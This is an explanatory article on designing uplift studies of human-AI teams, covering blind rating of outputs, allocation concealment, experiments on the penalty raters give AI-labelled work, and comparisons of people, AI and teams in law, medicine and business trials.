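# Judging human-AI teams by their final outputs while hiding whether AI assisted

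## What is judged and what is hidden from the judge

Blind judging of outputs tests whether people do better work with an AI system than without one. Researchers randomly choose who may use the AI, collect everyone's finished work, and give it to raters who do not know which pieces had AI help. A rater who distrusts or admires AI would then have to guess which pieces to mark down or up for that reason. AI developers and governments increasingly rely on experiments like this when deciding how to release and regulate AI systems.

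*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the Central Bank of Ireland ran with 143 of its employees, about 7% of its workforce. Employees chose to answer questions about either insurers' solvency reports or a large insurance dataset. Everyone first completed a short exercise without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly chose some employees to use a web tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the rest worked without it. For the solvency reports, two graders marked each answer against a list of criteria fixed beforehand, and the researchers averaged the two marks. For the dataset, graders compared the answers with known correct values. The graders did not know which employees had used the tool.

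The AI group averaged 2.21 points on the documents, 17% more than the other group's 1.89, but scored lower on the data, with 32.3 points out of 40 against 36.5. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but researchers still design trials in much the same way.

### Teams, arms and raters

A human-AI team is one or more people doing a task with access to an AI system, judged as a unit, without dividing credit between the people and the AI. If an analyst hands in a memo, the memo is the output, whether the analyst rewrote every sentence the AI proposed or pasted its answer unread.

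A rater scores or compares the outputs, and can be a model. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored each reply individually against a rubric ten times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Two economics students then marked a random tenth of the replies without knowing who had access to AI, and their marks agreed well with the model's.

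An arm is a group in an experiment that works under one condition. The Irish trial had two arms, people alone and people with AI. Some studies add a third arm, AI alone, because a team can beat unaided people and still do worse than the AI by itself. Choi and Schwarcz (2025), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, graded law exams from all three. With basic prompts, GPT-4 performed like a mediocre student. With the best prompts, it outscored both the average unaided student and the average student with access to it.

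The labels on a trial's arms can mislead. In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students in two groups wrote and revised legal memos, and both groups used Google's Gemini for the last revision. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* points out that the trial compared using AI from the start with using it only for the final edit.

People who work on AI policy call such experiments uplift studies. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define them as studies of how much access to or use of an AI system changes human performance on a task relative to a control group. They interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies. All but one of the studies were randomized trials, biology was the most common subject, and the median study had 110 participants. The name "uplift" is flawed because it implies that performance improves. *Principles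 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 rules for such trials, prefers "treatment effect", which also fits a result like the Irish data task.

Nearly all of these studies randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated and skilled might choose AI more often, and their memos might be better for that reason alone. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in these and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. Those differences tend to shrink as the groups grow, and statistical tests estimate how large a gap in results chance could produce.

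### Who does not know what

Blinding raters to whether AI assisted is different from choosing independent raters. A rater with no stake in the result can still hold firm views about AI, and only blinding keeps those views from affecting the marks. Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, registered an Australian trial in which senior public servants from outside the study mark the answers. The registration does not specify whether those markers know which answers had AI help.

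Blinding the participants is usually impossible. A drug trial can give the control group a sugar pill, but people know whether they have been talking to a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues found that practitioners regard this as a standing limit on uplift studies, because what people expect of AI can change how they work. Participants without AI may get discouraged and try less, which makes the AI look better than it is, or they may work harder to prove themselves, which makes it look worse. Blinding the raters cannot remove either effect, because the work they receive already reflects it. Whether the effect counts as an error depends on the purpose of the study. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool may want to include the effect of expectations, whereas a researcher trying to isolate what the model can do will want to exclude it.

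The analysts who compute the results also decide which incomplete answers to drop and how to treat odd values, and they can drift towards choices that favour the result they hope for. To prevent this, medical trials commonly label the groups X and Y, as *Allocation concealment and blinding* describes for the committees that monitor patient safety. In an example from SPIRIT's *Blinding (masking)*, guidance for people who write trial protocols, an employee outside the research team enters the data so that the researchers can analyse them without knowing the groups. An AI study can easily do the same, but its analysts must also not see the chat logs until they have fixed the main comparison, because only the AI-assisted group has them.

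Allocation concealment comes before all of this and means that whoever enrols participants cannot foresee which arm the next one will enter. Rethinking Clinical Trials gives the example of a clinician who thinks a treatment is bad for older patients, predicts the next assignment, and holds those patients back. A manager who sees that the next place is in the AI arm could likewise hold back a weak writer. The arms would then differ before the writing began, and the difference would show in the scores even if the raters were perfectly blinded. Concealment is possible even where blinding is not. In the Argentine study, the platform assigned people automatically after they had consented and filled in a questionnaire, so no recruiter could steer anyone into a particular arm.

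Schulz and Grimes (2002), in *Blinding in randomised trials*, complained that many medical researchers confuse blinding with allocation concealment, and that "double blind" means different things to different people. Under the *Principles and Guidelines*, researchers should therefore report who was blind in each role, from participants to analysts. For clinical trials, the EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved* also calls for a report of how the blinding was done.

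### From finished work to a score

Under output-only scoring, raters see only the finished work, without drafts, chat histories or timings. Blinding almost requires this, since a chat history would immediately reveal whether AI assisted. But hiding the process is a separate decision, and it prevents raters from judging what was good or bad about the process.

Format normalization means giving all outputs the same layout, length or style so that their appearance doesn't reveal their source. Raters can otherwise use formatting to guess who had AI help, just as Cruces and colleagues looked for emojis and bullet points to catch control participants who had secretly used AI. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a mild version, which is to strip the metadata (hidden file details such as the author's name) and shuffle the order. Heavier editing risks erasing part of what researchers mean to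 measure. In the Argentine rubric, for example, organization accounted for four of the ten points for writing, so rearranging every reply to a standard plan would have removed differences that raters were supposed to score.

In blinded adjudication, reviewers who also do not know which arm a case came from settle disputed or important cases. The Irish researchers averaged their two graders' marks, so an answer on which the graders disagreed widely could get the same mark as one on which they agreed. An adjudicator would read the disputed answer and decide which grader was right.

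Suppose a ministry wants to know whether an AI system improves its analysts' briefing memos, and sixty analysts volunteer. All sixty write a short memo unaided before a computer randomly assigns thirty analysts to the AI arm. Both arms get the same source documents and 75 minutes. A clerk with no other part in the study replaces names with numbers, deletes the metadata, puts each memo into one template and shuffles the pile. Two raters score every memo out of ten. If their scores differ by more than two points, a senior reviewer who also does not know which arm the memo came from sets the score. The statistician receives a file with the groups labelled X and Y, and settles the analysis before the clerk reveals which group had AI.

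### Older forms of blind judging

Most of these methods are old. In Song dynasty China, examiners marked civil service papers with the candidates' names covered. Clerks also recopied the papers so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting, an early form of format normalization. Many universities now mark exams by candidate number, and many journals withhold authors' names from reviewers.

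Schulz and Grimes trace blinding in medicine back more than two centuries. The closest precedent for AI studies is a British trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948. One group received injections and the other only bed rest, so anyone on the ward could tell who was getting the drug, but the specialists who read the chest X-rays did not know which treatment each patient had received. Similarly, participants in an AI study know whether they had AI assistance, but the judges who read their memos do not.

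Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the results blind. They describe their study, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, as the first randomized trial of AI assistance in human legal analysis. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

### The quantity a blind study estimates

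A study of this kind estimates how access to a particular AI system affects the quality of finished work, as judged by raters who do not know where the work came from. Let *q*(1) be the score these raters would give a person's output if that person had access to the AI, and *q*(0) the score without access. Nobody can observe both scores for the same person doing the same task for the first time. But if the study randomly assigns people to work with or without access, the difference between the two groups' average scores estimates the average of *q*(1) − *q*(0).

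If raters knew whether AI had assisted, each score would also include their reaction to that label, *b*(1) for work with AI and *b*(0) for work without. The difference between the arms would then estimate the average of *q*(1) − *q*(0) plus the average of *b*(1) − *b*(0), and nobody could separate the two from the scores alone. In the Irish document task, the AI group scored 0.32 points higher. If the graders had known the arms and taken half a point off every AI-assisted answer, the AI group would have scored 0.18 points lower with the same answers. Blinding removes the label term to the extent that raters cannot guess the arm.

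The Argentine study measured the effect of access to AI, which differs from the effect of using it. Of the people offered the assistant, 84% used it, and the researchers suspected 13% of the control group of using AI against the rules. The gap in use was therefore about 71 percentage points, compared with 100 if everyone had complied. Cruces and colleagues compare participants by assigned group, whether or not they used AI, an approach known as intent-to-treat. Among less educated participants, access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores spread among less educated people without AI). Dividing by the 70-point gap in use within that group gives a rough effect of use, about 1.8, assuming the offer of AI changed scores only through its use. The effect of access is probably more relevant to an organization deciding whether to buy licences for everyone, since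 some of its staff won't use the tool either.

The estimate is also uncertain, and the uncertainty can be large in a small trial. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds and baseline scores, Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.23 points on the document task, with a standard error of 0.11, so gains from just above zero to about 0.45 fit their data reasonably well.

This quantity leaves out a good deal, however precisely researchers estimate it. It does not include the time or money the work took. If fluent prose hides a wrong figure from the raters, they credit the memo for its prose without marking it down for the figure. They cannot see near-misses, which are errors during the work that someone caught or that did no harm by luck. They also cannot see defects that surface months later, when somebody acts on the memo. The score does not measure whether the analyst understood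 the memo, or deskilling, the loss of the ability to write the next one without AI. Because the raters never learn the source, their scores cannot predict how a client would rate the same memo after hearing that AI helped write it. The client may rate it lower, an effect known as the disclosure penalty.

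## Deciding whether to hide AI use from raters

Hiding AI use takes work and withholds information from raters, so it is worth doing only if that information would change their scores. Researchers test this by showing people the same work under different labels, so any gap between the ratings should come from the label. Most of these experiments found that people rate work lower when they believe AI made or helped make it, but the size of the penalty varies a lot, and a few experiments found no penalty.

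### The same writing under different labels

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used texts that people had actually written with AI. The researchers paid 407 people in the United States to write an argumentative essay or a short story of 200 to 250 words. Of these, 158 worked alone, 107 wrote their own draft and could have ChatGPT polish it, and 142 had ChatGPT write the first draft and then steered the revisions. Another 786 people each rated six of the pieces from one to five stars. The researchers told 406 of the raters how the pieces were written and did not tell the other 380.

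Raters gave lower ratings to both essays and stories when they knew that ChatGPT had written the first draft. When they knew that ChatGPT had only polished the text, they rated stories lower, but the effect on essays was unclear. Knowing that the writer had worked alone made no clear difference. Raters who were confident in their own writing took 0.32 stars off the AI-drafted essays (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.48), and less confident raters took off 0.23. Raters who knew little about ChatGPT took off 0.39.

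Disclosure also made raters disagree more about the same piece, most clearly for AI-drafted essays and AI-polished stories. Some raters evidently cared much more than others about the AI's role. In a study that reveals AI use, the average rating would therefore depend more on who was on the panel, so the study would need more raters per memo to get an equally precise average.

Disclosing AI use affected essay rankings more than a third of a star might suggest. AI-drafted essays made up 63.6% of the top tenth when raters knew nothing about AI use, but only 24.5% when they knew. About a third of all the essays were AI-drafted, so disclosure took them from heavily overrepresented at the top to somewhat underrepresented. The share of AI-polished essays in the top tenth rose from 24.3% to 45.4%, so raters who knew about AI use were not simply rejecting every essay written with AI help. Story rankings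 barely changed, which Li and colleagues suggest is because AI-drafted stories had not stood out from the others to begin with.

The writers chose how to work, for varying pay, because the researchers also wanted to know how much people valued the assistance. The experiment therefore can't show whether drafting with ChatGPT produces better essays. The comparison between informed and uninformed raters is sounder because the researchers assigned raters randomly, but informed raters saw six pieces written in the same way, while the others saw a mixture. Someone who reads six smooth AI drafts in a row may come to expect smoothness and mark each one lower, even without being told that AI was used, so part of the drop in ratings may come from how the pieces were grouped.

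Swapping the labels is a more direct test. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed raters pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which was better. The pairs were Wikipedia introductions with AI rephrasings, summaries of news articles, and persuasive paragraphs. Some raters saw no labels, some saw correct "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" labels, and some saw those labels swapped. The researchers collected 16,200 choices. The table gives the percentage that went to the human-written text.

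| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, raters slightly preferred the AI's texts. With labels, they preferred whichever text was labelled human, even when a model had written it. The swing is large partly because raters had to choose one text. When two texts are about equally good, a mild preference for human work can decide the choice, so a large swing doesn't mean that raters thought the text labelled AI was much worse. The researchers also asked the raters without labels to guess which text was human before choosing, so those raters knew that AI might be involved.

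### Attempts to make the penalty go away

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on this question, with 16 preregistered experiments and 27,491 participants. Participants read a poem or story, usually written by ChatGPT, and the researchers told them that either an AI model or a person had written it. Believing that AI wrote the piece lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg teaches.

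In most of the experiments, the researchers tried to shrink the penalty. They varied the narrator, compared poems with prose, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens or robots. They asked some readers to judge the writing for objective quality and coherence instead of artistry. They had others first read about AI's impressive cognitive or emotional abilities, or gave the AI a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. In one experiment, giving the AI human traits seemed to increase it, but this effect didn't appear in two follow-ups.

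The last three experiments in Dolan (2026), *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, are the most relevant to judging human-AI teams because they described the writing as a collaboration. Readers judged a story just as harshly when they believed a person had used AI as a tool as when they believed AI had written it alone. One of these experiments used prize-winning stories by human authors. Readers who thought a person had written the story with AI found it less appealing by 0.390 points, and readers who thought AI had written it alone by 0.393. Telling readers that a person was involved therefore did not improve the story's ratings, whereas in the essay experiment AI polishing did little harm.

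The researchers attribute the penalty mainly to authenticity, because readers who believed AI was involved also found the writing less authentic, and lower authenticity went with lower ratings. But they measured authenticity without varying it independently, so a reader who dislikes AI might have marked a story down on both scales. *Know Your Author* (2026) suggests that apparent effort may matter too, since readers may value a story less if they imagine a machine producing it in seconds.

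In the same team's earliest experiment, reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), 1,383 people rated short fictional and factual pieces about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance and the Mona Lisa. Believing that ChatGPT was the author made no significant difference to ratings of quality, creativity or enjoyment. In a second experiment, with 1,342 people, the same belief lowered the ratings of poems, mostly those in the first person. The team later left the first experiment out of the 16 because it included factual writing. Including it gives a similar overall result, but the experiment suggests that raters may penalize plainer writing less.

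### When raters know the worker

When raters in a workplace study are managers or colleagues of the people whose work they score, an AI label can change their view of the person as well as the work. Christoph Riedl, a professor at Northeastern University, analysed 13 studies across many jobs. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* reports that managers consistently marked work down once staff disclosed that a chatbot had helped, because they assumed the chatbot had done most of it. Employees could reduce the penalty by keeping control of the core task and stating exactly what they had done themselves.

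Disclosing AI use also lowers trust. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes experiments in which investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Frequent AI users reacted this way too. That finding fits poorly with the essay experiment, in which raters unfamiliar with ChatGPT marked AI drafts down most. Researchers therefore can't count on a panel of experienced AI users to be neutral.

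Disclosure can also change the work before any rater sees it. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* finds that people who expect their audience to learn about their AI use adjust how they work with the AI, because they fear that nobody will recognise their own creative contribution. The Next Web reports that engineers at Adidas stopped using AI altogether when the company made them credit it. Researchers who blind their raters should therefore tell participants about the blinding before they start work. Otherwise some people in the AI arm may avoid the tool to protect their reputation, and the trial will measure a more timid use of AI than the researchers intended.

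### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people

Most label experiments compare ratings of work labeled "AI wrote this" with ratings of work labeled "a person wrote this". If the ratings differ, readers could be marking AI work down, marking human work up, or both. Researchers need a third group that sees no label to tell which.

In one experiment on advertising, ten professional writers from a large consulting firm and OpenAI's GPT-4 produced adverts and campaign messages, both separately and with access to each other's drafts. About 1,200 people then rated the results. Some knew nothing about the source, and others knew how each text had been produced. Knowing that a professional had written a text alone made raters more satisfied with it and willing to pay about 20% more for it. Knowing that AI had written a text or contributed to it made no significant difference. However, with only about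 100 raters for each combination of source and label, the experiment could have missed a small penalty for AI use.

In the notation of the previous section, the result of a trial comparing people with and without AI is off by *b*(1) − *b*(0), the difference between raters' reactions to the two labels. In the essay experiment, *b*(1) was negative for AI-drafted work and *b*(0) was close to zero. In the advertising experiment, *b*(1) was close to zero and *b*(0) was positive. The difference is negative in both cases, so either bias would make the human-AI team look worse than it was.

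### Which judgments the label changes

Labels seem to change what people say about work more than what they do with it. Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the start of a story by GPT-4, in an experiment summarised in *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026). Those who thought ChatGPT had written it rated it lower for authenticity, creativity and literary merit, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much for the ending. In one of the 16 creative-writing experiments, the AI label also did not significantly change whether readers would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. In another experiment, labels made no difference to how persuasive people found policy messages.

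In one experiment, Nikolova and colleagues found that labelling slogans as AI-generated had both large and small effects. They showed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands three slogans encouraging people to drink enough water, and told them that the slogans came either from a marketing professional or from AI-powered marketing software. Participants rated the same slogans lower in quality when told they came from AI. They also found the task of judging them slightly less meaningful, by about 0.07 standard deviations, and were 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, which about 26% of all participants did. Labels can therefore change behaviour as well as ratings, although the drop in offers came mainly from the Dutch participants.

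*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) describes a large experiment on how people use ideas, rather than how they rate them. Participants saw example ideas, some from AI, before producing their own. Telling them which examples came from AI had no overall effect on the results, but they were more willing to knowingly borrow AI ideas when the task was hard.

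The penalty, then, is most likely when raters give an overall impression of quality or creativity and believe AI did the central part of the work. It should be smallest where the criterion leaves little room for opinion. A grader who checks an analyst's total against a known correct value, as in the Irish data task, has almost no room to penalize AI use. Telling raters to be objective is not a substitute for such a criterion, since it did not reduce the penalty among readers of stories. There is little evidence on trained graders with a detailed rubric, who matter most for workplace trials. Nearly all of these experiments used members of the public, many of them recruited online and paid a few dollars, and most used language models that are now several generations old.

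### A gain that turns into a loss

Return to the ministry that wants to know whether AI improves its analysts' memos. Suppose that blinded raters would give the AI-assisted memos an average of 6.80 out of ten and the unaided memos 6.50. The team's true advantage is then 0.30 points. Now suppose that the raters know which memos had AI help and take 0.45 points off each of them. The AI arm's average falls to 6.35, and the study reports a loss:

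0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15

If the raters instead added 0.45 points to every unaided memo, the averages would be 6.80 and 6.95, and the reported loss would be the same. A penalty of this size is plausible because the 6.2% average penalty for creative writing would take 0.42 points off a score of 6.80, although nobody has shown that policy memos suffer as much as stories. Real evaluations have gone wrong in a similar way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which readers favoured news articles with a human byline even when blind evaluators had rated the computer-written versions more credible.

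Recruiting more analysts would reduce the random error around the estimate, but the estimate would still centre on −0.15, so the ministry would only become more confident in the wrong answer. The ministry also cannot add a standard correction of 0.45 points afterwards, because the penalty depends on the task, the wording of the label and the raters. Labelling the arms would also penalise people who had access to the AI but did not use it, like some participants in the Argentine study.

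The ministry could measure the penalty in its own study by telling a randomly chosen half of the raters which memos had AI help. The blinded raters' scores would provide an estimate of the difference in quality between memos written with and without AI help. Comparing this with the same estimate from the informed raters would show how much the label changed the result. This design requires more raters, since each half must be large enough to give a precise estimate, but both halves can rate the same memos.

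The ministry can hide the arm without lying by telling raters that it is comparing several ways of writing memos and will not say which memo came from which. It is harder to decide whether to mention AI. In the advertising experiment, telling raters that some texts might come from AI, without saying which, changed their ratings only slightly. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people lose trust in AI-written content when they believe it is mixed with human work. The memos from a two-arm trial are such a mixture, and raters who know this may start looking for signs of AI. It is therefore safer to say no more about AI than honesty and the study's ethics rules require.

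### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied unblinded assessors for much longer, and their evidence at first looks contradictory. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes. They found that unblinded assessors, on average, exaggerated the benefits of the experimental treatment when the outcome required judgment. Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) compared trials with blinded assessors and trials with unblinded ones across many medical questions, and found no average difference in estimated treatment effects.

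Both findings can be right because they come from different comparisons. When a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients in the same trial, knowledge of the treatment is almost the only thing that can explain a consistent gap between them. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and investigators may have used both because they expected bias, so the gap may be larger in those trials than in others. Comparing separate trials covers far more of medicine, but those trials also differ in their patients, treatments and general quality, which can hide the effect of blinding. Poor reporting can also lead reviewers to misclassify a trial as blinded or unblinded. And the average effect can be near zero even if unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit in some trials and understate it in others.

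Like the reviews by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, the label experiments on AI hold the work constant and change only what the rater believes. They are good evidence that labels can bias scores, but they don't show how far the published studies of human-AI teams with unblinded raters are wrong on average. Estimating that would take a comparison across many such studies, with the difficulties that Moustgaard and colleagues faced.

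The likely direction of the bias also differs. Medical assessors often hope a new treatment works and so tend to inflate its benefits, whereas most people in the label experiments marked AI work down. An unblinded AI study is therefore more likely to understate the team's advantage, unless its raters want the tool to succeed, as they might if they helped build or buy it.

### When raters should know

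Everything so far assumes that a lower score for identical work is a mistake. This is true if the score is meant to describe only the work itself. If raters also have to judge something the work doesn't show, knowing whether AI assisted can be useful evidence, and hiding it may make their judgments worse.

The case for telling raters about AI use is clearest when authorship matters. A teacher who marks an essay to find out what a student can do needs to know whether the student wrote it. An employer reading a job application is in a similar position, because polished writing is weaker evidence of an applicant's ability when AI may have helped. But *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* uses a model of how evaluators learn about expertise to show that AI can make their judgments of candidates either less or more accurate, depending on whether it narrows or widens the visible gap between experts and everyone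 else.

People also ask for disclosure so that someone is accountable for the work, but naming a responsible person may achieve this better than labeling the work as AI-assisted. *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (Turner, 2026) explains why the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* does not generally require authors to disclose AI use. Authors remain responsible for everything they publish, and a disclosure does not help an editor check whether the results support the conclusions. It also makes reviewers suspicious of honest authors, and dishonest authors can avoid that suspicion by not disclosing. The methods section should still report any AI used to conduct the research, so that other scientists can understand how the authors got their results. A ministry could likewise hold an analyst responsible for a memo without telling the raters whether the analyst used AI.

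The case for disclosure is stronger when a reader has to decide how much of the work to check. Language models can invent a reference or a figure that looks normal, and a reader with only an hour can't verify everything. The Next Web reports that the coding platform OpenHands marks the lines that AI wrote so that reviewers know to examine them closely. A minister's adviser who is about to act on a memo may want the same warning. Raters in a trial may not need it, because the researchers can have someone check every figure in every memo from both arms, which is fairer than checking only the memos that raters suspect.

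Some studies aim to measure how people react to AI use itself. For example, a design agency that must tell clients when it uses AI will want to know how clients judge work disclosed as AI-assisted. Raters in such a study should see the same notice that clients will see, because their reaction seems to depend on how much of the work they think the AI did.

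## Choosing the comparison and the score

Blinding can keep raters' opinions of AI out of the scores, but a study's result also depends on whose work the researchers compare with the team's and how they score it. Researchers should decide both before collecting any work, so that the results cannot influence either decision.

### How a third arm changed the conclusion

In a late 2023 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians,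 who didn't know which group each answer came from, graded the answers against a rubric.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. In that comparison, GPT-4 seemed to help little with diagnosis. But the researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times and mixed its answers with the physicians' for grading. Its median score was 92%. A hospital that saw only the first comparison might drop the tool, but the second gives it a reason to find out why physicians got so little out of it.

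The AI-alone arm also had weaknesses. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while the physicians wrote theirs on the spot, so part of the gap may reflect the researchers' skill at prompting. The arm also had only 18 answers, and its estimated lead over the physicians without GPT-4 was 16 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 30.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases and the rubric to test whether a different way of working would help. Their 70 physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to list its own diagnoses alongside the physician's and comment on both. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%. Those who answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's answer averaged 82%. The average with conventional resources was 75%. The AI alone averaged 87% in the paper's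 results section and 90% in its abstract. Neither group using AI differed significantly from the AI alone, but with only 30 AI answers in the comparison, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

The 75% is the average of the first answers from the same physicians who later revised them, so their rise to 82% includes anything they would have gained just by looking at the case again. A third group that revised its answers without AI would have separated that gain from the effect of the AI. The 85% is easier to interpret because it comes from other physicians, whom the researchers assigned at random.

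*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also lacks an arm in which physicians could use guidelines or search tools. Physicians answered 16 questions, each first without help and then with a model's suggestion, and the researchers asked them not to consult textbooks or colleagues. The physicians might have improved just as much with a search engine, which nearly all of them have at work.

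Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, included more of the realistic alternatives. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but lower than plans from leading models alone. The researchers also calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for advice from the individual models. That comparison matters where the alternative to AI advice is a long wait for a specialist.

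### Better than people, or better than both

Let *H*, *A* and *T* be the average scores of people alone, AI alone and the team. Researchers call the team's lead over people "augmentation" and its lead over the better of the two "synergy":

augmentation = *T* − *H*

synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *A*)

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses a set of experiments in which people classified hotel reviews as real or fake and identified birds in photographs. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks. The table also includes the GPT-4 diagnostic trial.

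| Task | People alone | Team | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The human-AI team beat unaided people on all three tasks, but it beat both people alone and AI alone only on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

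Their meta-analysis pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Compared with the better one, teams scored 0.27 lower on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options and 0.19 higher on tasks that involved creating something. The lead on creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

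Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI and extracts their results. In its October 2026 run, teams scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The first figure draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of those results, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone, so most published experiments can't show whether the person added anything to the AI's work.

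The new averages need some caution because they mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The synergy measure also uses the higher of two noisy averages as its baseline, which tends to overstate the true baseline and make teams in small studies look slightly worse than they are.

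Whether a study needs an AI-alone arm depends on the decision it will inform. If the law requires an analyst to write and sign every memo, the ministry can decide whether to buy the tool by comparing analysts with and without it. If the ministry could let the AI draft routine memos unsupervised, it also needs an AI-alone arm to find out whether the time analysts spend on those memos improves them.

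### Four arms at Procter & Gamble

A comparison with other people can be just as useful. In 2024, researchers ran a one-day product development workshop at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports results for 791 professionals, 776 of whom provided complete data. They worked on real problems from their own business units, alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Business and technology experts who did not know the condition or anything about the submitters scored each proposal from 1 to 10. Each proposal received more than three evaluations on average.

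Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, which a study of individuals alone could not have shown. Adding AI to a pair raised the score by about 0.15, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

The experiment had no AI-alone arm. This matters because many participants with AI submitted proposals in which more than three quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the tool. The scores can't show whether GPT-4 would have done as well with the same brief and no professional.

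### When the control group won't do without AI

A condition without AI is becoming harder to run. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, paid experienced programmers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR repeated the experiment from August 2025, some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

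The tasks most likely to show a large benefit from AI were therefore missing. The raw results suggested that AI cut task time by 18% for ten returning programmers and 4% for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose.

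Participants who accept the no-AI condition may still break it. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone in an internet-only control group can open a chatbot. Practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites, and offering an amnesty after the study so people can admit to cheating. Dropping everyone who confesses is risky, because the people left in the control group may be unusually patient or good at the task. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group, as the Argentine researchers did, and report how many broke the rules.

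Even a control group that follows the rules may be working in a way that people no longer do. Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so any estimate of AI's benefit is relative to some earlier tool. If the ministry's analysts already use a chatbot every day, the ministry would learn more by comparing the new system with that chatbot than with no AI.

### What counts as the output

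Researchers must also decide what participants hand in. In the workflow trial, physicians gave three next steps for each patient, but the AI produced seven, in no stated order. The researchers graded its first three. This lowered the AI's score if its best suggestion came after the third, but grading all seven would have given it more chances than the physicians had. Asking the AI for three ranked steps would have avoided the problem.

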